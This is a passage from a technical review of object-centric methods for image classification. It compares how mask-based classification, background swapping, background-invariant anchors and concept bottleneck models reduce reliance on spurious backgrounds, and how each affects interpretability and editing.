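Rubinstein and co-authors test the idea directly in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*. Their method, Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks (OCCAM), works in five steps and needs no training of its own:

1. A segmentation model divides the image into masks, one for each object or region.
2. For each mask, OCCAM paints everything outside it grey, crops the image to a square around the object and resizes the square to full size.
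3. An image encoder encodes each of these pictures separately.
4. A foreground score ranks the masks, and OCCAM keeps the one with the highest score.
5. A classifier labels the image from that encoding alone.

The encoder and classifier come from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP compares each picture with phrases of the form "A photo of X" and picks the closest. For Waterbirds, the phrases named individual species, and the chosen species determined whether the answer was "waterbird" or "landbird". Before scoring, OCCAM discards masks that cover at least six of eight points on the image border, a simple rule that already removes many backgrounds.

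A slot model can also supply the masks. Rubinstein and co-authors compared FT-DINOSAUR, a version of DINOSAUR that also trains the encoder, with two segmentation models, High-Quality Entity Segmentation (HQES) and Segment Anything (SAM). On MOVi-E, whose scenes contain 11 to 23 objects, the adjusted Rand index was 71.1% for FT-DINOSAUR, 87.2% for HQES and 84.7% for SAM. The difference was larger on mean best overlap, which measures how closely the masks fit the objects. FT-DINOSAUR scored 29.9%, HQES 63.8% and SAM 69.7%.

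This comparison favours the segmentation models, because they learned from images with outlines (about 151,000 for HQES and 11 million for SAM), while slot models learn to group pixels without outlines. Rubinstein and co-authors see no reason to rule out such supervision now that it is available. They used HQES in the main experiments because they could confirm that its training data did not include their test datasets.

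The next table gives results for a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14. UrbanCars shows city and country cars with misleading backgrounds and misleading second objects, such as fire hydrants or cows. ImageNet-9 puts objects from nine broad categories on backgrounds from other categories. ImageNet-D contains generated images of objects in unexpected places, such as plates in a swimming pool. The scores are worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and UrbanCars, and average accuracy for ImageNet-9 and ImageNet-D.

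| Masks | Rule for picking the mask | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 83.6% | 87.2% | 91.9% | 17.6% |
| Slots | Without the label | 83.8% | 95.2% | 84.0% | 52.4% |
| Slots | With the true label | 92.1% | 98.4% | 93.8% | 57.7% |
| Segmentation | Without the label | 86.8% | 95.2% | 88.6% | 60.4% |
| Segmentation | With the true label | 96.0% | 100.0% | 95.2% | 68.0% |

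Segmentation masks did at least as well as slot masks in every comparison, but the choice of rule often mattered more than the choice of masks.

### Picking the mask without knowing the answer

The highest scores all depend on the true label, because they come from picking the mask for which the classifier gives the correct answer the highest probability. A user with an unlabeled image could not do this. Rubinstein and co-authors include this rule to separate the quality of the masks from the difficulty of choosing among them, and do not recommend it for practical use. But their headline scores, and their claim to beat earlier methods on every benchmark, depend on it.

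The rule without the label uses five CLIP models and picks the mask on which their answers are least uncertain on average. With segmentation masks, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 3.2 points, compared with 12.4 points for the rule that uses the label. On ImageNet-9, it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points relative to the original images. A simpler rule, which picks the mask with the most confident answer from a single model, gave 78.6% on Waterbirds, which was also worse than using no masks.

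For comparison, last-layer retraining reaches 91.8% on Waterbirds and group DRO reaches 89.9%, according to figures reprinted in Rubinstein et al. Both methods were trained on Waterbirds images with group information, while OCCAM used no Waterbirds training images.

Using the true label to choose the mask could produce a high score even if the masks were useless. If a classifier guessed randomly between two labels on each of four masks, at least one guess would be right 15 times out of 16, so this rule would score about 94%. Rubinstein and co-authors checked for this on Waterbirds, where true outlines are available. In a random sample of 100 images, the rule picked something other than the bird in only five. Using the true outline of every bird gave 96.7%, slightly more than the rule's 96.0%. The high score on Waterbirds therefore reflects how well CLIP classifies the bird alone. They report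 no such check for the other datasets, so the 100% on UrbanCars is less certain.

On Waterbirds, the rule without the label does 9.2 points worse than the rule that uses the true label, but a standard test of foreground detection showed little difference between their scores. In that test, on ImageNet photographs, the score without the label ranked a true foreground object above a background region 89.6% of the time, compared with 90.1% for the score that uses the label. A detector can rank regions well across a whole collection and still choose the wrong region in many images.

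When the background is painted grey, such mistakes hide the object from the classifier. AlphaCLIP, a variant of CLIP, instead keeps the whole image visible and receives the mask as a fourth channel alongside red, green and blue. With segmentation masks chosen without the label, its accuracy on ImageNet-9 rose from 90.2% to 91.2%. But the visible background still caused errors on Waterbirds, where AlphaCLIP reached 89.1% with masks chosen using the true label, well below the 96.0% with grey backgrounds.

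### CounterAnimals and the cues that masks leave behind

CounterAnimals is a set of natural photographs of animals from 45 classes, split into those with common backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow, and those with unusual ones, such as polar bears on dirt. CLIP is less accurate on the unusual part, and the paper that introduced the dataset attributes this to CLIP's reliance on backgrounds.

Replacing the backgrounds with grey, using segmentation masks, reduced the gap between photographs of usual and unusual settings from 15.0 to 8.5 points, or to 8.8 when the rule for picking the mask did not use the label. The background pixels therefore account for less than half of the gap. Rubinstein and co-authors infer that the photographs of unusual settings are also harder for other reasons. They repeated the test with other CLIP models, and a gap of more than 5 points remained for all of them.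 For two models, removing the background made almost no difference.

Another possibility is that the masked animal still carries information about its setting. A floating duck has a flat lower edge where the water hides its body, and snow reflects light onto a bear's belly. An animal's pose may also differ between water and land, and a distant animal becomes blurred when OCCAM enlarges it. If CLIP has learned to associate any of these cues with particular animals, the common settings would keep some of their advantage on a grey background. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from Rubinstein and co-authors' explanation.

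Waterbirds can't show whether isolating the object removes reliance on the background in natural photographs either. Its birds come from other photographs, so the new landscape does not change their lighting, pose or outline. Removing the landscape's pixels therefore removes the misleading cue completely, apart from any strip that a loose mask leaves around the bird. In a natural photograph, the object and its surroundings affect each other, and those effects remain in the object's pixels even when the mask is perfect.

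### Using slots to rebalance the training data

Object-level encodings can also reduce reliance on the background without removing it. In *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations*, Arefin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present CoBalT, a two-stage method that uses slots to decide how often a classifier sees each training image.

In the first stage, CoBalT uses a slot model to group the patches of each image, then assigns each slot to the nearest entry, or concept, in a learned dictionary. No one names the concepts in advance, but in Waterbirds one looks like bamboo or trees and another looks like water. The dictionary typically holds many more concepts than the dataset has groups. In the second stage, CoBalT trains a separate classifier on whole images. For each training example, it picks a concept at random, then a class within that concept with a preference for rare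 classes, then an image of that class.

Suppose one concept matched the water backgrounds exactly. It would contain 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds from the training set, so water would predict "waterbird" 85% of the time. If the classifier saw both classes equally often within the concept, water would no longer predict the label. Taken literally, the published formula instead chooses each class with a probability inversely proportional to its number of images, so 85% of the examples from this concept would be landbirds.

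CoBalT reached 90.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, close to last-layer retraining and group DRO, although it needs no landscape labels. Arefin and colleagues report that this is about 3 points better than earlier methods without group labels. On UrbanCars, which has two misleading features, CoBalT scored 80.0%, while the best ResNet-50 method in Rubinstein and co-authors' comparison scored 90.8%.

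Unlike masking, balancing needs training images that run against the correlation between bird type and background. If no landbird appeared over water in training, the water concept would contain only waterbirds, and no choice of sampling rates could break the correlation.

### Using masks to train a whole-image encoder

Another option is to create the missing combinations by putting familiar objects on new backgrounds. This makes it easier to pick the right object, because the method can use the training labels. The trained classifier takes the whole image and needs no mask.

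#### Background swapping

AutoBackSwap, which Roder and Schweighofer (2026) introduced in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, works in three steps:

1. A small detector marks which patches of each training image belong to the object.
2. A generative model fills the hole that the object leaves, to make a complete background.
3. The method pastes each object onto randomly chosen backgrounds, with random changes of size, position and angle, and trains an ordinary classifier on the results.

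The detector for Waterbirds learned from 287 images, which one person labeled in just over four hours. The method uses a stricter threshold when it cuts out the bird and a looser one when it removes the bird from the landscape. This keeps water out of the cut-out and pieces of bird out of the background.

Roder and Schweighofer also trained models on a version of Waterbirds without the two rare groups, so that the background predicted the label perfectly. Worst-group accuracy was 33.4% for ERM, 27.6% for group DRO, 15.1% for last-layer retraining and about 92% for AutoBackSwap. The next-best result after AutoBackSwap was 79.1%, from an earlier augmentation method that used the birds' true outlines.

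Realistic backgrounds mattered little. Filling each hole with the image's average colour instead of using the generative model lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. Errors in the masks mattered more. Masks that were too large lowered accuracy slightly, but masks that missed parts of the bird lowered it sharply. The missed parts probably stayed in the extracted background, which the method then pasted behind birds of the other class.

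Gains were less consistent on Spawrious, a set of generated images of four dog breeds in six settings. In the hardest version of one task, AutoBackSwap raised worst-group accuracy from 51.3% to 64.3%. In the easiest version of another, it scored 88.9%, slightly below ERM's 89.1%. A large CLIP model not trained on Spawrious scored 79.9% on the harder task, perhaps because dogs are common in its training data. It scored only 31.5% on Waterbirds.

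#### Background-invariant anchors

Zaazou and Thomas (2026) change the encoder itself in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*. They start from the observation that CLIP and SigLIP 2 encode an object on a background as roughly the sum of the two:

z ≈ v_object + v_background

One test of whether image encodings are additive is the cosine similarity between the encoding of a combined image and the sum of the encodings of its parts. Among similar vision transformers, the average was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with 0.66 to 0.75 for networks trained without text. These values probably overstate the effect, because the encodings of all natural images point in broadly similar directions. If any two encodings had a similarity of 0.6, the encoding of one image would have a similarity of 0.67 to the sum of the encodings of two unrelated images.

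Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training (BAP) has two phases. In the first, it pastes one object onto K random backgrounds, encodes each image with a frozen copy of the encoder and averages the encodings. The object's contribution stays the same, while the backgrounds average out to a constant that carries no information about the class. The remaining background variance falls in proportion to 1/K, so 100 backgrounds leave a hundredth of the variance of a single one. This average, scaled to unit length, is the object's anchor a.

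In the second phase, the method pastes the object onto new backgrounds and trains the encoder f to map every resulting image x̂ to the same anchor:

L = 1 − cos(f(x̂), a)

The anchors need to be meaningful for the encoder to generalize to a different distribution. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced them with two random vectors, one for waterbirds and one for landbirds, the encoder still reached 90.2% worst-group accuracy on artificial images similar to its training data, but its accuracy fell to 11.7% on real photographs from a different distribution.

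With the real anchors and a linear classifier, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without the rare groups was 91.8% for CLIP and 92.7% for SigLIP 2. A control trained on the same pasted images with ordinary class labels reached 71.4% and 76.8%, so most of the improvement over the control must come from the training objective. Without a linear classifier, BAP was much less effective, raising SigLIP 2's worst-group accuracy from 50.9% to 59.1%.

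The rare groups are absent only from the linear classifier's data. The encoder was pre-trained on birds from the collection used to build Waterbirds, pasted onto random landscapes, so its data included waterbirds on land, although without labels.

On natural photographs of two pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimals, BAP improved worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points over the original encoders. In separating cars from trucks in NICO++, the gain over the original CLIP encoder was about 30 points, even though the pre-training images contained no trucks.

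BAP's worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when the masks were imperfect, from 91.6% with perfect masks to 89.9% with masks that included a rim of background and 90.5% with masks that cut off parts of the bird. Using rectangular boxes instead lowered it to 82.5%, probably because each box kept some of the original background. Cutting off parts of the bird did less harm in BAP than in background swapping, perhaps because BAP takes its backgrounds from separate photographs with no leftover pieces of bird.

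#### Diffusion-made variants

*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) uses a diffusion model to make four variants of each training image with new surroundings. A detector finds the object from its class name, SAM outlines it, and the diffusion model repaints everything else from prompts such as "lake" or "forest".

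The encoder then learns from pairs of variants that show the same object. A contrastive loss pulls their encodings together and pushes them away from the encodings of other objects in the batch. Finally, the method trains the network on the class labels, first with equal weight on every group and then with group DRO. It therefore needs a background label for each image, unlike the other two methods.

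Worst-group accuracy was 92.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 92.4% for the best competing method, 81.7% on MetaShift (compared with 78.3%) and 87.4% on NICO++ (compared with 87.3%). The gain was 0.1 points on Waterbirds and NICO++ and 3.4 points on MetaShift, where the spread between runs was about 2 points. Without the contrastive stage, accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 89.6%, below the 91.6% that Yadav and colleagues list for group DRO on its own. The generated images seem to help only when training explicitly compares them.

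#### Comparing the three methods

The next table compares the three methods' worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds. AutoBackSwap's accuracy is for the version that draws each background at random from the whole training set.

| Method | Encoder | Rare groups present: without method | Rare groups present: with method | Rare groups absent: without method | Rare groups absent: with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
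| AutoBackSwap | ResNet-50 | 74.9% | 93.1% | 33.4% | 91.7% |
| BAP | CLIP | 61.6% | 92.1% | 24.5% | 91.8% |
| BAP | SigLIP 2 | 67.4% | 93.2% | 21.9% | 92.7% |
| Diffusion-made variants | ResNet-50 | 70.8% | 92.5% | Not reported | Not reported |

Differences of one point between methods mean little because the methods use different encoders and training procedures. More importantly, AutoBackSwap and BAP perform almost as well without the rare groups. IRM, group DRO and last-layer retraining need data in which the correlation between background and label weakens or breaks. With AutoBackSwap and BAP, a person supplies the equivalent information by specifying that the background doesn't matter.

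Isolating the object can only remove reliance on spurious features outside it. Zaazou and Thomas note that their method would not work when the spurious feature is part of the object, such as a digit's colour in Colored MNIST. AutoBackSwap has the same limitation.

### When the background is evidence

Background swapping and similar methods treat any link between an object and its surroundings as spurious. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) argues against this because surroundings often help to identify an object that is small, blurred or partly hidden. In one of its examples, CLIP classifies a tight crop of a car as a "plug" with 46% confidence but recognises the car in the full image with 80% confidence. In another, CLIP misclassifies an apple as a tennis ball in the full image but classifies the crop correctly.

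The background is useful evidence if its relation to the label will hold wherever the classifier is used. For the bird half hidden in bamboo, the probability of a waterbird was 17% with the association between background and label from the training data, and 80% without it. If waterbirds remain rare in bamboo, 17% is the better estimate. In the invariance literature, such a background is a stable feature, even though it lies outside the object. Fungi are a natural example because many species grow only in particular conditions.

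The same paper cites a study in which Taesiri and colleagues trained one classifier on the objects in a subset of ImageNet and another on the backgrounds. The background classifier correctly identified nearly 75% of the images that the object classifier got wrong.

To measure what is lost when the background is removed, Janouskova and colleagues compared full images with crops around the object. They tested SigLIP 2 and a ConvNeXt network trained on labeled ImageNet photographs. Their test sets included Hard ImageNet, which contains classes with strong links between object and background, and ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

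| Test images | Model | Full image | Object crop | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| ImageNet | SigLIP 2 | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| Hard ImageNet | ConvNeXt | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% |
| Hard ImageNet | SigLIP 2 | 74.4% | 57.3% | 73.1% |
| CounterAnimals, unusual settings | ConvNeXt | 71.6% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| CounterAnimals, unusual settings | SigLIP 2 | 82.4% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
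| ImageNet-A | ConvNeXt | 10.4% | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-A | SigLIP 2 | 60.9% | 64.6% | 65.9% |

Cropping improved accuracy where backgrounds were unusual and usually reduced it where they were typical. On a dataset of fungus species, cropping lowered the accuracy of a biology-trained version of CLIP from 18.6% to 13.6%.

Some of these losses come from detector errors rather than missing context, because the detector sometimes crops the wrong object or only part of the right one. When Janouskova and colleagues used the true label to guide the detector on Hard ImageNet, combining the crop with the full image outperformed the full image alone. The rectangular crops also keep some background, so exact masks might cause larger losses.

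Their method for combining the two, RCOR, needs neither outlines nor the true label. A detector proposes several boxes and gives each an objectness score w, which is high for a complete, prominent object. A classifier then labels each crop with some confidence p, and the method keeps the crop with the highest product w·p. It uses that crop's label if

w·p > w₁·p_full

and the full image's label otherwise. Here w₁ is the highest objectness score in the image, and p_full is the classifier's confidence on the full image.

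Suppose the detector finds a boat with w = 0.8 and a gull with w = 0.6, and the classifier has only bird classes. It labels the gull's crop with confidence 0.9 and the boat's with 0.3. Multiplying each confidence by w gives 0.54 for the gull and 0.24 for the boat, so the method keeps the gull. If the full image gives a confidence of 0.6, its product is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the method takes the label from the gull's crop. If reeds hid the gull and lowered the crop's confidence to 0.5, the crop's product would be 0.30, and the method would take the label from the full image.

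The combination matched or beat the full image in seven of the table's eight rows. The gains on ordinary ImageNet photographs are small, and Janouskova and colleagues attribute part of them to the general benefit of combining two predictions. On Waterbirds with corrected labels, a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy was 88.5% on full images, 92.1% on crops and 91.4% with the combination.

The rule works less well when the full-image classifier is confidently wrong. On Spawrious, a ConvNeXt trained and tested on full images scored 37.9% and one trained and tested on crops scored 94.3%, but the method scored only 83.0% when it combined them. The full-image classifier's confidence measures how strongly the background predicted the label in training, so it can't show whether that relation still holds. Accuracy on held-back training images did little to reveal the problem, because it was close to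 its maximum even though checkpoints of the full-image model varied widely in how much they relied on the background.

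## Which formulation is easier to interpret and control?

A user may want to know which features a model relies on, and to correct the model when it relies on the wrong ones. Object-level encodings help because they show where in the image each piece of information comes from. However, slots and invariant features are both unnamed, so a readable explanation usually requires someone to supply named concepts.

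### Three tests

Suppose a driving system labels camera images "stop" or "go", and one image shows a pedestrian on a crossing. In the training images people mostly crossed at marked crossings, so the painted stripes predict "stop" almost as well as the people do. A user wants to know whether the system is reacting to the person or to the stripes. Three tests show how far a representation can help, where a "unit" is any part of it, such as a single number, a slot or a mask:

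- **Naming:** can a person say what the unit stands for?
- **Faithfulness:** does the explanation match what the model used?
- **Editing:** does changing the unit change the output as intended?

A representation can be easy to read but unrelated to how the system reached its answer. This can happen when a second program writes a caption, such as "person on a crossing", after the system has answered.

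### Invariant features and identified latents

IRM does not identify what each feature represents, because invariance is a property of all the features together. Mixtures of variables can predict the label just as well as the separate variables. Suppose p measures whether a person is in the road, v measures how close the nearest vehicle is, and the right score is 3p + v. A network could instead learn u = p + v and t = p − v, and compute the same score as 2u + t.

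The last layer still shows exactly how much u and t contributed to the answer, but the user doesn't know what either of them means. Editing also fails, because raising u by 1 while t stays fixed raises both p and v by a half, so the user can't add just a person to the scene by changing a single unit.

Identified latents rule out such mixtures, but the theorems don't determine which learned variable represents which factor. A person still has to label them, for example by decoding images with a high and a low value of each one. Once labeled, the latents can do well on all three tests. A classifier that receives only the causal latents can't use anything else, and a user can change one latent and see the effect on both the answer and the decoded image. This all depends on the encoder recovering the right variables, and a fixed-order encoder may swap the latents for two interchangeable pedestrians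 from one image to the next.

Labeling latents by hand takes time. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people tried to work out what two units stood for from five images that strongly activated each unit. The units came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an encoding through many units, only a few of which are active at once. One unit responded to leafless branches and the other to bodies of water. Naming the two units and estimating their responses to images took 25 minutes on average, which is partly why the study used only two. These units had no identifiability guarantee, but labeling identified latents is the same kind of task.

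### Slots and object masks

A slot comes with a mask, so a user can see that one slot covers the pedestrian and another the crossing. The mask doesn't show what the individual numbers in a slot represent, and these may mix the pedestrian's position, clothing and pose. Mansouri and colleagues note that object-centric learning had not addressed how to separate such properties without labels. A user can therefore delete the pedestrian's slot or replace it with another, but can't change only the pedestrian's position unless the model also separates properties.

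The mask also doesn't fully show what the model used. Brady and colleagues showed experimentally that a slot can store information about objects outside its mask. A classifier that reads every slot might also ignore the pedestrian's slot. Deleting that slot and rerunning the classifier is a better check of whether the classifier used it than looking at the mask.

*Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual reasoning* (Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel, 2026) describes slots as "uninterpretable" until a further step maps them to labelled concepts. Its method divides each slot's encoding into one block of numbers per property, such as shape or colour. A small classifier predicts each property from its block, and a penalty discourages correlation between blocks. During training, the method reassigns some numbers from properties the model predicts well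 to those it predicts less well. A separate program then applies logical rules to the predictions.

This method needs concept labels for 1% to 15% of the training images (1% is 700 images on CLEVR). Tiwari and colleagues report that the rules were about as accurate as competing systems trained end to end. But the correlation penalty assumes that properties are independent, which is true of CLEVR's randomly generated objects but often false in photographs.

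Masks applied to pixels, as in OCCAM, give a stronger guarantee about location. If everything outside the pedestrian is grey, the classifier can't have used the stripes to label that picture, although other regions can still influence which mask the method selects. The user can choose a different mask and see whether the answer changes. A mask does not show whether the classifier used the person's legs, coat or outline, and it doesn't let the user change only one of them.

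### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the names into the model. One network, g, predicts a list of concepts that people have chosen in advance, such as "bone spur" or "black wing". A second, f, predicts the label from those concepts alone. Training needs images with labels for both the concepts and the final answer, and Koh and colleagues compared three ways of doing it:

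- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts, while f learns to predict the label from the true concepts.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- **Joint:** both learn together by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss.

They tested these on 36,369 knee X-rays with 10 clinical concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes. The bird photographs come from the collection that supplied the birds for Waterbirds. The X-ray labels are severity grades from 0 to 3, for which the table gives the root mean squared error.

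| Model | Knee severity, error in grades | Bird species, share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using concepts did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it reduced accuracy on the birds by at least 2.4 points. Koh and colleagues also tried to recover the same concepts from the standard network after training. They used linear probes, which are simple models that predict a concept from a network's internal features. The probes were wrong on about 9% of bird attributes, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. Like the standard network, IRM does not train on concept labels, so probing its features may be just as difficult, but this experiment did not include IRM.

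Editing worked well when the concepts were accurate. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections came from the dataset's annotations, so the result assumes a doctor would supply the same values. The independent model had the lowest error once all ten concepts were corrected, probably because its second network was trained on true concepts.

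In another joint model, with a λ of only 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. Training had put so much weight on the final grade that the units no longer matched their names. A unit labeled "bone spur" can therefore look interpretable even though correcting its value does not reduce the error.

Koh and colleagues also point out that editing a concept changes the model's prediction, not the world. A named concept does not necessarily cause the outcome it helps predict. For example, swelling may help predict arthritis without causing it, so correcting the "swelling" unit can improve the diagnosis even though reducing a patient's swelling would not cure the disease.

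Concepts can still reduce reliance on the background. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the pairings for the test. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of test images, compared with 48.2% for the joint model. They attribute the difference to concepts being shared by species with different backgrounds, which makes "black wing" less closely tied to any one background than a species is. They do not expect this benefit from an arbitrary set of concepts. The concept predictions were wrong about 7% of the time on this dataset, roughly double the rate on the original photographs.

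An expert can check only a few concepts per image, so it matters which ones they check. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) therefore limits each user to a fixed number of corrections. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) replace the network that maps concepts to an answer with a tree-based model that shows which combinations of concepts affect that answer. They report that correcting the concepts this model identifies significantly improved performance on four datasets.

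*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a written caption as the bottleneck. Adding one concept typical of the correct class to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points on the 20 classes the model misclassified most often. This shows that edits can steer the classifier, but not that a user who doesn't know the correct class would choose a helpful edit.

### Concepts for each object

A standard concept bottleneck has one list of concepts for the whole image. If the list contains "person" and "red", the user can't tell whether the person or a parked van is red. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) introduces a method, OCB, that makes a separate list for each object:

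1. An object detector proposes boxes. OCB removes boxes that are very small, very large or uncertain, and any box that overlaps heavily with a more certain one. It keeps at most k boxes.
2. OCB crops the image to each box. A program called SpLiCE uses CLIP to describe each crop, and the whole image, with a few active concepts from a large vocabulary.
3. OCB combines these lists into one.
4. A linear layer predicts the label from the combined list. It is the only part that OCB trains.

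The combining step determines what the user can trace. Suppose "person" has a strength of 0.2 in the whole image, 0.6 in a box around a pedestrian and 0.5 in a box around a cyclist:

| Rule | Result for "person" | What the user can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 | Which box each value came from |
| Maximum | 0.6 | That at least one list contains a person |
| Sum | 1.3 | Total strength, but not which box |
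| Count | 3 | How many lists contain a person, including the whole image's |

A fifth rule keeps both the sum and the count. When two people are present, the count is 3 because the whole image also has a list.

The experiments compared OCB with a bottleneck that uses only whole-image concepts. One version of this baseline had as many active concepts as OCB, to check whether the number of concepts alone could explain the difference in scores. The task on PASCAL-VOC and COCO is to identify every kind of object in a photograph, measured by mean average precision. The task on SUN397 is to identify the type of scene, and on COCOLogic it is to choose one of ten classes that depend on combinations of objects, such as "a couch or chair, and no person". Both are measured by accuracy. All values are percentages.

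| Dataset | Whole image | Whole image, longer list | OCB, boxes from Mask R-CNN | OCB, boxes from SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | 82.4 | 82.9 | 85.8 | 84.4 |
| COCO, broad categories | 84.7 | 86.3 | 87.3 | 86.9 |
| COCO, specific categories | 59.2 | 61.7 | 64.1 | 63.3 |
| SUN397 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 75.3 | 75.1 |
| COCOLogic | 58.8 | 60.0 | 68.8 | 62.4 |

OCB scored highest on every dataset, but its gain over the longer list on COCOLogic depended on the detector. The gain was 8.8 points with Mask R-CNN, which was trained to detect COCO's object categories, the same ones COCOLogic uses to define its classes. With SAM, which can outline any kind of object, it was 2.4 points. Five of COCOLogic's ten classes together make up about 2% of the images, so overall accuracy barely reflects performance on them.

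No combining rule was best everywhere. With up to seven boxes from Mask R-CNN, the scores were:

| Rule | PASCAL-VOC | SUN397 | COCOLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 82.6 | 74.3 | 62.2 |
| Maximum | 83.3 | 74.0 | 65.3 |
| Sum | 83.0 | 73.7 | 65.4 |
| Count | 85.6 | 68.9 | 59.8 |
| Sum and count | 85.7 | 69.3 | 60.2 |

Counting improved results on PASCAL-VOC but worsened them on the other two datasets, which the paper attributes to overfitting. Some COCOLogic rules, such as "exactly two categories of cat, dog and bird", count categories rather than individual animals. Two dogs and a cat satisfy that rule just as one dog and one cat do, so the number of animals can mislead a linear layer.

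Concatenation is the only rule that always preserves the link between concept and object. Each added box lengthens the linear layer's input, which the paper gives as the likely reason for concatenation's lower scores. Concatenation also brings back a fixed order, because OCB sorts the boxes by certainty, so the layer has to learn separate weights for "person" in the first box, the second box and so on. The loss in score was small with fewer boxes. With three, concatenation scored 66.3% on COCOLogic, still well above the whole-image baselines.

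OCB's linear layer makes it easy to check how the model uses the concepts, but the concepts themselves may be wrong. The crops are rectangles that include some background, so the "person" concept could be active partly because of the stripes under the pedestrian's feet. The paper reports noisy concepts for small crops. It also cites a study by Debole and colleagues, who found that bottlenecks built on vision-language models can be accurate even when their concepts agree poorly with expert annotations.

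### The pedestrian example

Suppose a bottleneck model with one value for "person" and one for "crossing" computes this score, and the system stops if the score is positive:

score = 1.0 · person + 1.5 · crossing − 1.2

With both concepts at 1, the score is 1.3 and the system stops. If a user sets "person" to 0, the score is 0.3 and the system still stops. If the user instead sets "crossing" to 0, the score is −0.2 and the system drives on with a person in the road. Two edits have revealed that the model relies too heavily on the stripes, and the user can correct the weights. The other forms allow less direct versions of this check:

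| Form | What the user can inspect | What the user can edit |
|---|---|---|
| IRM features | Unnamed numbers and their weights | Any number, with unknown meaning |
| Identified latents | One variable per property, once labeled | The pedestrian's position or the brightness of the stripes |
| Slots | The region each slot covers | The pedestrian or the crossing as a whole |
| Masks | The exact pixels the classifier receives | Which region the classifier receives |
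| Object concepts, concatenated | Named concepts for each box | "Person" in one box only |

None of these edits helps much if the label depends on where the pedestrian is. A person on the crossing and a person waiting beside it can produce the same list of object concepts, and a grey background hides the difference.

### Editing separate objects in a generative model

In *Unsupervised Causal Generative Understanding of Images*, Anciukevičius, Fox-Roberts and colleagues (2022) built a model with separate variables for each object's shape, colour and position. It generates each object in 3D, places it in the scene and renders the image using a fixed rule. To edit a photograph of a scene, a user infers the variables, changes one and renders the scene again. The model's design determines what the position and colour variables mean, but not what each number encoding a shape means.

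A variable for the whole scene represents how objects usually occur together. When the test scenes have unfamiliar layouts, Anciukevičius and colleagues replace the learned layout pattern with one that treats all positions as equally likely. Because the encoder may also fail on unfamiliar images, they search directly for the variables that best reproduce the image. The search makes small improvements and occasionally replaces a single object at random.

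They tested the model on two synthetic datasets. One shows rooms with three or four objects. The other shows an arrow that always points at the odd one out among three other objects. The out-of-distribution scenes had new positions, combinations, numbers of objects or camera angles. The table gives the adjusted Rand index for the object outlines:

| Model | Rooms, familiar | Rooms, out-of-distribution | Arrows, familiar | Arrows, out-of-distribution |
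|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 81% | 68% | 71% | 57% |
| Full model, encoder instead of search | 82% | 44% | 70% | 40% |
| Slot Attention | 94% | 66% | 48% | 26% |
| Slot Attention with search | 83% | 68% | 35% | 32% |

Separate object variables were not enough without the search (second row), even though that version received several views of each scene at test time and the full model received only one. The search was not enough without separate objects either. On the rooms, a version with one vector for the whole scene reconstructed familiar images better than the full model, at 32.1 decibels compared with 24.1. Out of distribution, it fell to 17.1, while the full model fell only to 21.8.

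Anciukevičius and colleagues state that their model was best on every out-of-distribution task except depth estimation on the arrow scenes, but in their results, Slot Attention with search reconstructed the out-of-distribution images slightly better on both datasets. Its outlines were no better on the room scenes and much worse on the arrow scenes.

The editing results are pictures of altered scenes, with no measure of how often an edit succeeds. The method also needs several views of each training scene with known camera positions, and its search is slow because it renders a complete image at every step. Anciukevičius and colleagues did not test it on natural images.

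Separate variables can also make an edit too local. If a user moves the odd object in an arrow scene, the arrow stays where it was because the model links the two only through the scene-level variable. This is correct when the user wants to change only the object, but not when the arrow is supposed to follow it.

### What object-level explanations cost

Object-level explanations are longer. OCB produces a list of concepts for each box and another for the whole image, so seven boxes give eight lists. Combining them gives one list but may hide which object a concept belongs to.

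Object-centric models also inherit the errors of the model that finds the objects. On COCOLogic, OCB's accuracy with the sum rule fell from 68.8% with three boxes to 65.4% with ten, probably because the extra boxes included faulty and duplicate detections. *RobustCLEVR* (2023) found that object-centric models are not robust to corrupted images.

The rules for what counts as an object can exclude something important. With Mask R-CNN, OCB discards boxes that cover less than 1% of the image. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a pedestrian in a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high falls just below that limit. The pedestrian would then have no list, and an explanation made of the remaining objects would still look complete. OCB also discards a box that overlaps too much with a higher-confidence one, so a child in front of an adult might also be excluded.

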